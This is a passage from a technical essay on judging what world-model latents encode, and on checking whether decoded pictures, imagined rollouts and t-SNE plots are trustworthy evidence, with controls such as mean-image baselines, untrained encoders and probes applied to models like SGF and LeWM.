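Decoders can also output details that the latent does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with three hand-designed image descriptions, which contained no colour because they were computed from greyscale versions of photographs. They trained decoders to produce colour pictures from these descriptions. The decoders often got the colours right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees, because they had learned during training which colours usually go with which shapes. They left some areas grey, for instance on people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

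A good reconstruction could easily mislead someone inspecting a model of Pong. Suppose the computer's paddle usually follows the ball, and the latent encodes the paddle but not the ball. A decoder could then draw the ball at about the right height most of the time. The latent would contain some information about the ball, but only what can be inferred from the paddle, so the picture would be wrong when the computer is about to miss. Testing the decoder on frames where the ball and the paddle are at very different heights would reveal the problem.

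Decoders built to produce realistic images are riskier, because their pictures look convincing whether or not they are accurate. In one experiment, *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) moved the latent of a low-resolution image towards the latent of a different image. Both decoders it tested turned the wrong latent into a fully natural-looking picture, and standard measures of image quality did not detect the error. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found the same problem in work that reconstructs what people saw from brain scans. A generative model trained to make realistic images made the pictures plausible, but they did not accurately reflect what the person had seen. The data set also lacked diversity, so a method could do well by sorting scans into a few familiar kinds of image.

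Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the weight of such evidence as a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

Here $T$ means that the claim is true and $C$ that the output looks convincing. If $C$ is nearly as likely when the claim is false, the ratio is close to 1 and seeing $C$ is almost no evidence. Suppose a realistic decoder always draws a sharp ball, and the claim is that the latent encodes which of 100 places the ball is in. Seeing a sharp ball has a ratio of 1, because the decoder would draw one even if the claim were false. Seeing it in the *right* place has a ratio of about 100, because a guess would be right only one time in 100. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that processing data cannot increase the information it contains. Crisper pictures from the same latent are therefore better evidence only if they are also more accurate.

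The denominator has to be measured on cases where the object is absent. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) did this while testing whether video models keep track of hidden objects. It scored how often the output of VideoMAE, a model that fills in missing parts of a video, indicated a ball. When the test used a plain ball, the score was between 0.73 and 1.00 even for videos in which no ball had ever appeared, because the way the readout normalised small patches of the image made any flat object match an empty patch. With a chequered ball, the score for videos without a ball fell to 0.10 or less.

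### Drawing many pictures from one latent

A squared-error decoder merges all the frames that fit a latent into one average. The decoder of Bordes and colleagues, called RCDM (Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model), instead draws them one at a time. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. In each training step, the program adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to an image $o$, and the network $h$ has to estimate that noise from the noisy image and the latent $z$ of the clean one:

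$$L = \lVert h(o + \varepsilon,\, z) - \varepsilon \rVert$$

To draw a picture, the decoder starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the latent. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same latent. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the latent contains whatever stays the same across these pictures and lacks whatever varies. For the lost ball, an ideal decoder of this kind would draw a sharp ball in a different place nearly every time.

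Decoded pictures helped to diagnose a failing image model that had been trained with VICReg, the method from which SGF takes its safeguard, but without the usual random changes of colour. A classifier using the model's features was right on 95% of training images and about 20% of new ones. Pictures decoded from the latent of a guitar matched its colours but not its shape, which supported the suspicion that the model had learned only colours and textures.

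Bordes and colleagues also trained a new decoder for each of three copies of another VICReg encoder, saved at different points in training. The same control would help to interpret LeWM's training pictures. With the encoder saved after one pass through the data, the decoder turned the latent of a parrot into vehicles in similar colours. Accurate shapes appeared only with later copies of the encoder.

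They also compared latents from before and after the projector. Those from before it fixed an animal's pose and size, while those from after it allowed both to vary. A decoder for a world model should therefore read the vectors that the policy or planner uses, which come from before the projector in SGF and after it in LeWM.

I-JEPA, an image model from the same family as LeWM, predicts the latent of a hidden block from another part of the image. In 2023, its developers used RCDM to inspect these predictions. They froze the model, trained an RCDM decoder on the averaged predictions for 300,000 iterations, and generated several pictures for each hidden block. The back of a bird or the top of a car appeared in the correct pose every time, while the fine details and background changed. The developers concluded that the prediction contains the object part and its pose but not the fine details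 or background.

A feature can stay the same across pictures decoded from one latent even if the latent doesn't encode it, because the feature may hardly vary in the training data. Every decoded picture of Pong, for example, will contain a court whatever the latent. Drawing too few pictures can also hide uncertainty. Bordes and colleagues drew seven per latent in one of their comparisons. If a latent leaves two ball positions equally likely, all seven pictures will agree only one time in 64, but if one position has a probability of 90%, they will all show it 48% of the time. The decoder may also favour one possibility more than it should. A feature should count as encoded only if it stays the same for one latent and changes correctly when the latent comes from a different frame. Bordes and colleagues tested this by enlarging, shifting or recolouring the original image and checking whether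 the decoded pictures changed accordingly.

When a feature varies across the decoded pictures, the decoder may simply have failed to use information that the latent contains. Encoding the pictures again tests this. If pictures with the ball in different places all return to the original latent, the encoder ignores the ball's position. If their latents differ, the decoder failed to use the position. Bordes and colleagues encoded their pictures and looked up the nearest of 50,000 real images. For the four self-supervised encoders they tested, the nearest image was almost always the original, with an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16, compared with 5.65 for an encoder trained to classify. This is good evidence that the decoder follows the latent closely, but ImageNet photographs are very different from each other. In Pong, thousands of frames differ by only a few pixels, so a decoded picture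 could have the ball slightly off and still be closest to the original. The distance between the latents would be more informative there than the rank.

### How two world-model papers judge their own decoders

*LePlanner* uses two separate decoders to inspect LeWM latents, and relies on them to different degrees. For TwoRoom, the decoder reaches 54.8 dB on held-out episodes, and its error is 324 times smaller than that of the *mean image* (the average of all frames). *LePlanner* therefore treats faults in the decoded predictions as faults of the world model. This seems justified, because the mean image has an error of 0.00193, and a decoder that lost anything responsible for even 1% of that error would reach at most about 47 dB. Little changes in TwoRoom apart from the agent's position, so a decoder that lost the agent could not come close to 54.8 dB.

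For Push-T, the decoder's error on fresh frames is only 3.7 times smaller than the mean image's, so it leaves about 27% of the pixel variance unexplained, compared with 0.3% for TwoRoom. Its error corresponds to about 29 dB, slightly worse than the picture with the lost ball. *LePlanner* considers this good enough to locate the T-shaped block and the agent, but does not treat blur as evidence about the model. The caution about blur is sensible, but the claim about location is harder to assess because the decoder's scores are all for whole images and none measures how far the decoded block is from the real one.

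Encoding and decoding a real frame shows how much error arises before the dynamics model makes any prediction, but other tests are needed to divide that error between the encoder and the decoder. *LePlanner* uses this control and goes too far when it says that any difference from the original is "the decoder's fault and nothing else". If the encoder discards the block's exact angle, the block will come out blurred even with a perfect decoder.

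Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, face the opposite problem, because their decoder draws something that should not be recoverable. Their model, LeWAM, predicts both latents and robot actions. They added moving objects that have no effect on the task, such as two wobbling grey boxes in Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object. They trained a decoder after freezing the model. In the decoded pictures, the boxes are either missing or in the wrong place. They believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes.

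*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucination as meaningful-looking content that the reconstruction procedure adds and that is not faithful to the true image. Blur and missing texture don't count. A misplaced box fits this definition if the latent contains no information about the box. There is reasonable evidence that it contains none, since a linear model predicting the boxes' positions from the latent had an R² of 0.00, no better than always predicting the average position. But there was a weak correlation of 0.16, and a linear model can miss information that a decoder can use.

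There are also more ordinary explanations. If the boxes vary only slightly around a usual position, a decoder trained with squared error that has no information about a particular frame will average over the possibilities and draw slightly blurred boxes near that position. The decoder might also have memorised training frames, since the task has only 200 demonstrations. It would help to shuffle the latents across the same frames and decode them again. If the boxes came out just as accurately from the wrong latents, their position in the picture would not depend on the latent.

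### Controls

Training a second decoder on an untrained encoder of the same design shows how much can be reconstructed without any learning in the encoder. Both decoders should have the same size, data and number of updates. Rescaling the latents so that each number has the same spread also helps, in case the untrained encoder's latents hardly differ from frame to frame. If the trained encoder still gives a much better picture of the ball, training has at least made the ball easier to recover. Otherwise, the picture is no evidence that training helped.

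Comparing a decoder's error with the mean image's error accounts for a background that never changes. In the lost-ball example, the decoder's picture is exactly the mean image, so the ratio of their errors is 1 and the failure is obvious despite the 30 dB. The comparison is less useful when other things move. Suppose the frame also has two paddles of 16 pixels, each equally likely to be at any of eight non-overlapping heights. The mean image then has a total squared error of $2 \times 16 \times (1 - 1/8) = 28$ for the paddles and 3.96 for the ball. A decoder that draws the paddles perfectly but loses the ball has an error of only 3.96. The mean image's error is about eight times as large, which is more than twice the ratio that *LePlanner* reports for Push-T.

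Researchers can find out how good the pictures could be by training the encoder and decoder together as an autoencoder, with a latent of the same size. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with AlexNet and treated the result as an upper bound. The autoencoders' pictures from the higher layers were much better than those from the fixed classifier, so layer size and a weak decoder did not fully explain the blur in the classifier's pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the gap to estimate how much information AlexNet had lost by learning to classify.

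The bound is only approximate. Their autoencoders did best with the fourth layer and had a fairly high error with the first, even though later layers receive only what earlier ones pass on. They suggest that the first layer's coarse sampling loses a lot of information and that deeper networks learn more about what images usually look like. An autoencoder is also trained to reduce error over the whole frame, so it may lose the ball too. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal's Pong agent played far worse from an autoencoder's reconstructions than from real frames. If both the autoencoder and the world model lose the ball, comparing them is weak evidence about whether the latent could have kept it.

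Decoders also need testing on whole unseen episodes. Setting aside random frames is not enough, because the frames just before and after each one remain in the training data. *LePlanner*'s results for Push-T suggest how much this matters. Its decoder was 7.1 times better than the mean image on a random split of frames, but only 3.7 times better on fresh frames. The fresh sample had only 256 frames, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. *FactorJEPA* (2026), which predicts street scenes, goes further and keeps test frames out of every decision about the decoder, including when to stop training. It also trains the decoder only on latents of real frames, because a decoder that learned to turn predicted latents into the correct images could hide the dynamics model's mistakes.

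None of these controls replaces measuring the error on the object itself. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) measured how well objects could be located in robot scenes after a 3D reconstruction method redrew the scenes. On one data set, the score fell from 2.00 for the real frames to 0.64 for the redrawn ones, before any world model had made a prediction. The flaws that most reduced image quality were not necessarily the ones that made objects hard to locate.

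For Pong, one could find the ball in the decoded picture and measure its distance from the real ball. Comparing only the pixels where the ball really is would give a perfect score to a decoder that painted the whole court white. Zhang and colleagues use H-JEPA's decoder only for illustration and measure each object separately with a small network that predicts its position from the latent. They divide the squared error by the variance of that object's position, so a value of 1 means the network does no better than always giving the average. The same division works for pixels. Over the 400 pixels where the ball can appear, the decoder's squared error of 3.96 equals their total variance, so the result is 1 whether or not the decoder draws the paddles perfectly.

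## What do decoded imagined rollouts show about long horizons?

A good reconstruction shows that the encoder kept the ball in one latent. But SGF's policy and LeWM's planner work mostly with latents that the dynamics model predicted, and the ball can disappear from those even if every encoded latent contains it. Researchers check for this by decoding each predicted step of an imagined rollout into a picture.

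### The procedure

The encoder first turns a few real frames, the context, into latents. No further real frames enter. The dynamics model extends the sequence one prediction at a time, and the decoder draws each of them. In pseudocode:

```
latents = [encoder(o) for o in context]
for a in actions:
    z = dynamics(most_recent(latents), a)
    latents.append(z)
    show(decoder(z))
```

On Push-T, LeWM starts from three frames and makes each prediction from the three most recent latents, so from the fourth prediction on, all three are its own predictions. Each prediction covers five environment steps. SGF starts from a single observation, which contains four frames. One SGF step covers four frames of the game, so a 30-step rollout is about two seconds of play.

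Both models learn to predict only one step ahead, but in a rollout every error feeds into the next prediction. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $c$ and adds a new error of size $\varepsilon$. After $k$ steps the error is

$$e_k = \varepsilon\,(1 + c + \dots + c^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{c^k - 1}{c - 1}$$

After 30 steps this comes to $9.6\,\varepsilon$ if $c = 0.9$, $30\,\varepsilon$ if $c = 1$, and $164\,\varepsilon$ if $c = 1.1$. Two models with the same one-step accuracy can therefore produce very different long rollouts.

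### Recorded actions and chosen actions

If the actions come from a recorded episode, every imagined frame has a real counterpart, so a viewer can check details such as the ball's position. When the policy picks the actions, the imagined game soon departs from the recordings, and a viewer can judge only whether the frames look plausible. Researchers can sometimes obtain the real frames by running the chosen actions in the real environment from the same starting point. The Atari games in SGF's benchmark are deterministic, so restoring the emulator's state and replaying the actions would produce the exact frames needed for comparison.

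Recorded actions are an easier test than planned ones, because the dynamics model learned from actions like these. A planner searches for actions with a good predicted outcome, so it tends to find ones whose outcome the model overrates. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Mind the Gap*. They froze LeWM and added a second dynamics model that makes longer jumps. Each jump is guided by a *macro-action*, a code of 32 numbers that summarises a stretch of ordinary actions. On Push-T, they made two jumps in a row and compared the predicted latents with those of the recorded episode. With recorded macro-actions, the squared error was 0.081 after the first jump and 0.216 after the second. With macro-actions chosen by the planner, it was 0.347 after the first and 0.011 after the second.

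The planner picks macro-actions that bring the last predicted latent as close as possible to the goal, so the tiny final error doesn't show that the model is accurate. The error on the first jump matters more, because the controller uses that predicted latent as its next target. Some of the 0.347 error may be harmless, as there can be more than one route to a goal. But when Caselli and colleagues decoded the planner's targets, the pictures were diffuse and the block had no clear position, which a rollout under recorded actions would not have revealed. The pictures became sharper when they kept the search close to macro-actions from the training data.

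### SGF's thirty steps in three games

Robine and colleagues show one imagined 30-step sequence from each of three games, Kung Fu Master, Ms Pacman and Seaquest. They conclude that the dynamics model can run for this long "without accumulating notable model errors". This would be a good result for a model as simple as SGF, whose transition network has no memory beyond the stacked frames and actions. The policy trains on rollouts of only ten steps.

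The sequences are shown without real frames for comparison, so they can support a claim that the rollouts are plausible but hardly a claim that they are accurate. In Ms Pacman, a ghost that turned left when the real one would turn right would look just as plausible. The pictures can also easily stay sharp if little changes. The transition network adds its output to its input latent, so if it predicted zero change at every step, the decoder would draw the same sharp picture 30 times.

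Three examples also give little idea of how often rollouts fail. If one sequence in five went badly wrong, three sequences drawn at random would all look fine 51% of the time. The researchers selected these three as illustrations, so they are even weaker evidence of the failure rate. They do show that SGF can sometimes produce recognisable frames well beyond its training horizon, and they make complete collapse in those games very unlikely. They don't include Pong, whose small, fast ball would be a harder test.

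Another of SGF's experiments fits poorly with the claim. Robine and colleagues lengthened the rollouts used for policy training from 10 steps to 15, and the average score fell in all five games they tried. In Pong it dropped from 14.8 to −0.4. They ran each setting five times, and Pong scores in their main experiment had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. If the spread was similar here, the drop is about 2.4 standard errors. Prediction errors in steps 11 to 15 may be the cause, but so may the smaller number of starting points the policy trained from, because they cut the rollouts per batch from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of imagined steps constant.

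### What LeWM's rollouts keep and lose

Maes and colleagues encode three frames, have LeWM predict what follows under a given sequence of actions, and decode the predictions with a decoder trained after LeWM. In Push-T, the imagined agent and block closely follow the real ones. In OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the decoded predictions preserve the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube, but gradually lose the orientation of the gripper at longer horizons.

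A probe (a small network trained to predict a known quantity from frozen latents) could barely recover the gripper's rotation even from latents of real frames. The later errors in the gripper's orientation may therefore not come from the dynamics model, which had little rotation information to lose. Perhaps the orientation looks right at first because the decoder infers it from the arm's position, and goes wrong once the predicted position is slightly off. Encoding and decoding the later real frames would show whether the dynamics model contributes to the error.

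Hegde and colleagues decoded the three context frames as well as the five frames imagined using recorded actions. In Push-T, the block is in the right place throughout, but its rotation is blurred. The blur is already present in the context frames, so the dynamics model cannot have caused it.

*LePlanner* compares three rows of images: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the imagined frames. The real frames come from executing the actions its controller chose. In a TwoRoom episode, where the agent has to pass through a door in a wall, the encoded and decoded frames match the real ones. In the imagined frames, however, the agent stalls at the wall, while the real agent goes through the door. The latent error jumps from 0.101 after the first block of actions to 1.85 after the second. In Push-T, the error grows smoothly from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks of actions,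 and the imagined T-shaped block stays close to the real one.

*LePlanner* attributes the TwoRoom failure to a smooth predictor that crosses walls when it should not, but the picture shows an agent that fails to get through an opening. Only the first block of actions was complete. The later blocks were partial and padded, so *LePlanner* warns that their errors are not directly comparable with the first block's. Some of the jump in error may come from the padding.

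### A decoder that has never seen a predicted latent

Comparing the three rows still does not isolate the dynamics model, because *LePlanner*'s decoder learned only from encoded latents. Let $z$ be the encoded latent of a real frame, $\hat z$ the predicted latent for the same moment, and $d$ the decoder. For a small prediction error, the two pictures differ by approximately

$$d(\hat z) - d(z) \approx J\,(\hat z - z)$$

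where $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at $z$. The picture shows only the part of the error to which the decoder responds, and training determines this response only for the directions in which encoded latents vary.

In Pong, about six numbers describe the state, so the encoded latents could lie close to a six-dimensional surface in a 512-dimensional space. A predicted latent can leave this surface in any of 506 other directions, and the decoder was not trained on such points. The displacement may have no effect on the decoder's output, so the frame looks perfect, but LeWM's planner would still count it as distance from the goal. Or the decoder may output nonsense even though the latent still encodes the ball's position in a form the policy can use.

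A decoded picture can also be sharp when the prediction is uncertain. If the ball could go up or down and the dynamics model cannot predict which, training on squared error favours the average of the two possible latents. If the latent encodes height roughly linearly, this average is the latent of a ball in the middle, and the decoder would draw one sharp ball where the real ball could not be. SGF and LeWM could both have this problem because each predicts a single latent instead of a range of possibilities.

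Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured how well a readout trained on encoded latents works on predicted ones. The readout was a small network, or head, that estimates how many frames apart two latents are. Singh trained it on pairs of real frames from TwoRoom, then replaced one encoded latent in each test pair with LeWM's prediction of it. The experiment used two versions of LeWM, a reproduction and the weights that Maes and colleagues released.

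| Model and training of the head | Error on encoded latents (frames) | Error on predicted latents (frames) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, encoded latents only | 12.47 | 12.86 | 3% |
| Released weights, encoded latents only | 10.37 | 18.04 | 74% |
| Released weights, both kinds | 7.37 | 8.21 | 11% |

The 74% increase could mean that the predicted latents put the agent in the wrong place, or that the head could not decode them properly. In the last row, training the head on both kinds of latent removed most of the gap, so the predicted latents must have contained much of the missing information. This favours the second explanation, though not conclusively, because the retrained head also did better on encoded latents and so had improved in other ways.

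A picture decoder has a far larger output than this head, so the percentages do not apply to it. But its input changes in the same way, and the first row shows that this change can be almost harmless. Singh developed the method on the reproduction and noticed the problem only when trying the released weights. Singh also argues that a linear readout works better when latents drift, but supports this with planning results rather than a direct comparison of the readouts' errors. These results come from one simple environment and one training run per model.

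### Training the decoder on predictions

An obvious remedy is to let the decoder practise on predicted latents. Caselli and colleagues froze their world model and trained a decoder on the encoded latent $z'$ of a future frame $o'$. They then added the predicted latent $\hat z'$ for the same frame:

$$L = \lVert d(z') - o' \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert d(\hat z') - o' \rVert^2$$

The researchers compare the real future frame with pictures decoded from its encoded latent and from the predicted latent. On validation data, the pictures averaged 36.9 dB from encoded latents and 33.1 dB from predicted ones, so the squared error was about 2.4 times as large for predicted latents. The researchers conclude that the predicted latents keep most of the visual information, and that the hierarchy's failures in control are more likely to come from planning.

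The conclusion holds for recorded macro-actions, which produced all the predicted latents in this test. The macro-actions the planner chooses lead to other latents, which the decoder was not trained on. The pictures of the planner's targets may therefore be diffuse partly because of the decoder.

Training the decoder on predicted latents can also hide the dynamics model's mistakes, a risk that *FactorJEPA* avoids. Suppose the dynamics model always places the block in Push-T five pixels too far left. If predicted latents differ recognisably from encoded ones, the decoder can learn to move the block back whenever it receives a predicted latent.

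Training two decoders, one on encoded latents only and the other on both encoded and predicted latents, would reduce this risk. If only the second draws the block correctly, the information has survived in an altered form. This would matter to LeWM's planner, because its goal is an encoded latent. If neither decoder can draw the block, the dynamics model has probably lost the information.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, train on whole rollouts. They tested the idea on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, instead of on images. The observation $u$ is a list of 64 numbers, and the latent has 32. In training, the model encodes one observation, runs on its own predictions for $K = 128$ steps, and pays a penalty for every decoded step that differs from the true one:

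$$L_{\mathrm{RDR}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert d(\hat z_{t+k}) - u_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

A decoded rollout is counted here as useful until its error reaches half the system's normal variability. The extra loss raised this time from 3.87 to 6.97 time units (about 39 to 70 steps) without adding any parameters. A forecast of no change stays useful for 2.4 units. At the published growth rate, a small initial error would grow by only about 35% in 6.97 units, so chaos is not the main limit at this range.

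This loss also trains the encoder and the dynamics model, so the decoder is not used for inspection only. Applying a stop-gradient to each $\hat z_{t+k}$ would fix that. Shah and Shrestha give some evidence that the decoder accounts for part of the gain. They measured the drift of predicted latents from the encoded latents of the true states, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. At a drift of 0.3, the decoded error was 0.38 with ordinary training and 0.28 with the extra loss. The comparison is approximate because the two models have different latent spaces. The model trained with the extra loss also drifted less.

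When Shah and Shrestha widened the latent from 16 numbers to 48, the useful time fell from 3.00 to 2.27 units with ordinary training but rose from 4.20 to 5.67 with the extra loss. This would be expected if a wider latent gives predictions more directions in which to leave the region the decoder knows. They tested only four widths, on a single equation, and call the trend descriptive. SGF's latent, with 512 numbers, is far wider than any of these.

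### Measuring drift without a decoder

Comparing the latents directly avoids the decoder altogether. The raw distance between a predicted and an encoded latent is hard to interpret, because its scale differs from model to model. Singh divides it by the error of a static baseline, which assumes that nothing moves:

$$\text{relative error after } k \text{ steps} = \frac{\mathrm{error}(\hat z_{t+k},\, z_{t+k})}{\mathrm{error}(z_t,\, z_{t+k})}$$

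A relative error of 1 means that the dynamics model does no better than repeating the last real latent. For the reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom, with recorded actions, the relative error was 0.066 after 5 environment steps, 0.090 after 25, 0.152 after 50 and 0.189 after 75. Singh could not test 100 steps because that would have needed 102 frames, and the longest episodes have 101.

The error grows slowly, with no sudden breakdown. This measurement is much better evidence of stability than a few decoded sequences because it compares predictions with what really happened. Still, a ratio of 0.189 may make the error seem smaller than it is. If the errors are squared distances, as in LeWM's loss, the predicted latent is about 43% as far from the true latent as the starting latent is. The absolute error probably grew more than the ratio did, because the agent usually moves further from its starting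 point in 75 steps than in 5.

The ratio would have exposed SGF's hypothetical frozen rollout, since a model that predicts no change scores exactly 1. It can't show what information the encoder failed to capture, because the encoder also produces the latents that the predictions are compared with. Even when Pong latents encode the ball, it may account for a small share of the distance between them. A rollout that tracks both paddles but loses the ball could then have a low relative error, and detecting this failure would require a decoder or a probe for the ball's position.

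### Teleported and recoloured objects

Maes and colleagues also checked how LeWM responds to impossible events, using a method from developmental psychology called *violation of expectation*. They define surprise as the difference between the future the model predicts and the one that occurs. For each environment, they made a normal episode, one in which an object suddenly changes colour, and one in which objects jump to random positions. Teleporting objects raised surprise significantly in TwoRoom, Push-T and OGBench-Cube ($p < 0.01$). Changing their colour had a weaker effect that was not significant.

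The LeWM paper takes the result as evidence of physical understanding, but the static baseline would also pass the teleportation test. Because it always predicts no change, its error is small while objects move normally and large when an object jumps across the scene. The spike in LeWM's error shows that the latent encodes where the object is, and that the model's ordinary errors are small by comparison. A test of whether the model has learned any rules of motion should use an impossible event with no unusually large movement, such as the agent in TwoRoom moving at its normal speed straight through the wall.

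The response to colour changes is probably weak because the encoder largely ignores colour. If an object's colour never varies in the training data, training gives the encoder little pressure to represent it, and ignoring it would not harm planning. A sudden colour change breaks the rules of these environments just as teleportation does, so a model that had learned that colours stay fixed should respond strongly to it. DINO-WM, which uses the features of a large pretrained image network, detected both colour changes and teleportation in TwoRoom and Push-T but neither in OGBench-Cube.

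### Tracing a failure to the dynamics model

All the rollouts so far started from ordinary situations. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched for valid starting positions from which a model's predictions go badly wrong. Among 12,016 possible starts in Push-T, 64 random tries found an error above their threshold in only 10.9% of runs, while their search method found one in 54.7%. A few decoded examples would very probably miss such positions.

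For LeWM, Shi and colleagues read the predicted positions with a probe instead of a picture decoder. In one TwoRoom example, they kept the target fixed and changed only where the agent started. The average error in the agent's predicted future position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. On latents of real frames, the probe's error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so they conclude that readout error alone does not explain the failure.

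The control rules out a probe that is bad at locating the agent from the new start, but it does not test the probe on predicted latents, where Singh's head lost so much accuracy. A loss of 74% would bring the probe's error to about 3 pixels, far below 89, so the dynamics model is probably responsible for most of the failure. However, a network's errors can be arbitrarily large on inputs far from its training data, and Shi and colleagues are careful to describe their LeWM results as a test of the whole pipeline, from prediction to readout.

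Measuring the relative error of the latents from both starting positions would help locate the fault, because it involves no readout. It would also help to train a new probe on predicted latents from many starts and measure its error on the failing one. If the new probe predicted the agent's position accurately, the predicted latents would still contain that position, but in a form the old probe could not decode. For DINO-WM, Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the predicted image features directly with the features of the simulator's frames.

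## What can a t-SNE plot of one episode say about temporal consistency?

A decoder is applied to one latent at a time, so it doesn't show how the latents of an episode lie relative to each other. Robine and colleagues argue that successive latents should be close together, a property called temporal consistency, because the dynamics model then has to predict only small changes, and the policy and value function get similar inputs at neighbouring moments. To check whether SGF has this property, they encoded one episode of Pong and plotted the latents in two dimensions with t-SNE.

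### How t-SNE places the points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It takes a set of latents $z_1, \dots, z_n$, without their order in time, and finds a point $y_i$ in the plane for each. It starts by converting distances between latents into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

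The closer $z_j$ is to $z_i$, compared with the other latents, the larger $p_{j|i}$ is. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from latent to latent. The user chooses a number called the *perplexity*, and the program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until

$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j\neq i} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If a latent had exactly $k$ neighbours, all equally likely, its perplexity would be $k$. A setting of 30 therefore gives every latent roughly 30 neighbours, whether it lies in a dense region or far from everything else. The program then averages the two directions and divides by $n$, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, so that all the values add up to 1.

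In the plane, t-SNE measures similarity with a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly with distance. At a distance of 3, its numerator is 0.1, while a bell curve of width 1 would give 0.011. Points that are only moderately similar can therefore be placed far apart, which reduces the crowding from squeezing many dimensions into two.

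Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The sum penalizes the two kinds of mistake very differently. A pair of neighbours that the plot has pulled apart, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$, adds 0.023, while a pair of distant points that the plot has put together, with the values swapped, adds −0.002. The sum penalizes these false neighbours only indirectly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and a higher $q$ for distant points leaves less for real neighbours.

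t-SNE positions the points by gradient descent from an initial arrangement, usually exaggerating the attraction between neighbours at first. It stops at a local minimum, so a different initial arrangement can give a different plot.

### SGF's two plots of Pong

In the plot for the standard SGF model, Robine and colleagues highlight one stretch of play, from when a new ball appears until a player scores. Its points form connected paths, which they take as a sign that successive observations have similar latents. They also trained a version with $\eta = 0$, which removes the prediction term from the representation loss and leaves the variance and covariance terms. Its latents form separate round blobs, which they consider harder to predict.

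The same change had very different effects on the scores in five games:

| Game | Random play | SGF | SGF without the prediction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 12.6 | −20.6 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 50.7 | 6.4 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 1,357 | 754 |
| Kung Fu Master | 259 | 20,170 | 17,009 |

In Pong and Boxing, the agent without the prediction term does no better than random play. In Kung Fu Master, it keeps 84% of SGF's advantage over random play. SGF's scores in that game had a standard deviation of 8,207 between runs. With ten runs of each version, the drop is less than one standard error and may be due to chance.

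The collapse in Pong fits the explanation that the policy needs temporally consistent latents, but removing the prediction term has other effects that could also explain it. SGF shifts and recolours the current and next observations independently before encoding them, so the prediction term also trains the encoder to ignore small shifts and changes of intensity. No other term in the representation loss does this. When Robine and colleagues kept the prediction term and removed these random changes instead, the Pong score was also −20.6. In addition, the remaining variance and covariance terms require only that the features vary and are uncorrelated, which an encoder can achieve with features that have little to do with the ball.

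The agent did well in Kung Fu Master without the term, so a t-SNE plot of its latents from that game would be informative. If they also formed separate blobs, that would show that a policy can do well despite them.

### Would an untrained encoder draw the same path?

Successive SGF observations share three of their four frames, but each shared frame moves up one position in the stack. The encoder has separate weights for each position, and the frame at every position changes between observations, so the overlap does less to make their latents similar than one might expect.

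However, the frames themselves change little. Suppose a simplified Pong frame has a ball of four white pixels and two paddles, each one pixel wide and 16 high. Between two observations, the ball leaves its old pixels completely, which changes eight pixels, and each paddle moves two pixels, which changes four. The squared difference is $8 + 4 + 4 = 16$. For two unrelated frames in which neither the balls nor the paddles overlap, it is $8 + 32 + 32 = 72$. Successive frames are therefore $\sqrt{16/72} \approx 0.47$ times as far apart as unrelated ones, and a random linear encoder with many outputs would roughly preserve this ratio.

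The ball contributes 8 to both sums, so all of the closeness comes from the paddles. The plot could therefore show a connected path even if the encoder had learned nothing or ignored the ball.

The version without the prediction term is a partial answer to this objection. It received the same overlapping observations, and its latents still formed blobs, so overlap alone does not guarantee a path. But its loss pushed latents apart, which may have destroyed a closeness that an untrained encoder would have kept. A third plot, from an encoder with random weights, would show whether overlapping observations produce a path without training.

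An untrained encoder is also a useful baseline for performance. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its experiments on training agents to handle new tasks without further learning. In Pointmass, where a point moves around a plane, the agent with the untrained encoder scored between 64 and 259 on four tasks, and the agent with the paper's trained encoder scored between 193 and 890. The observation in Pointmass is four numbers and the latent has 512, so the untrained encoder probably lost little information. Its low scores more likely come from how it arranged that information, since the method needs each task's reward to be a weighted sum of the latent's numbers.

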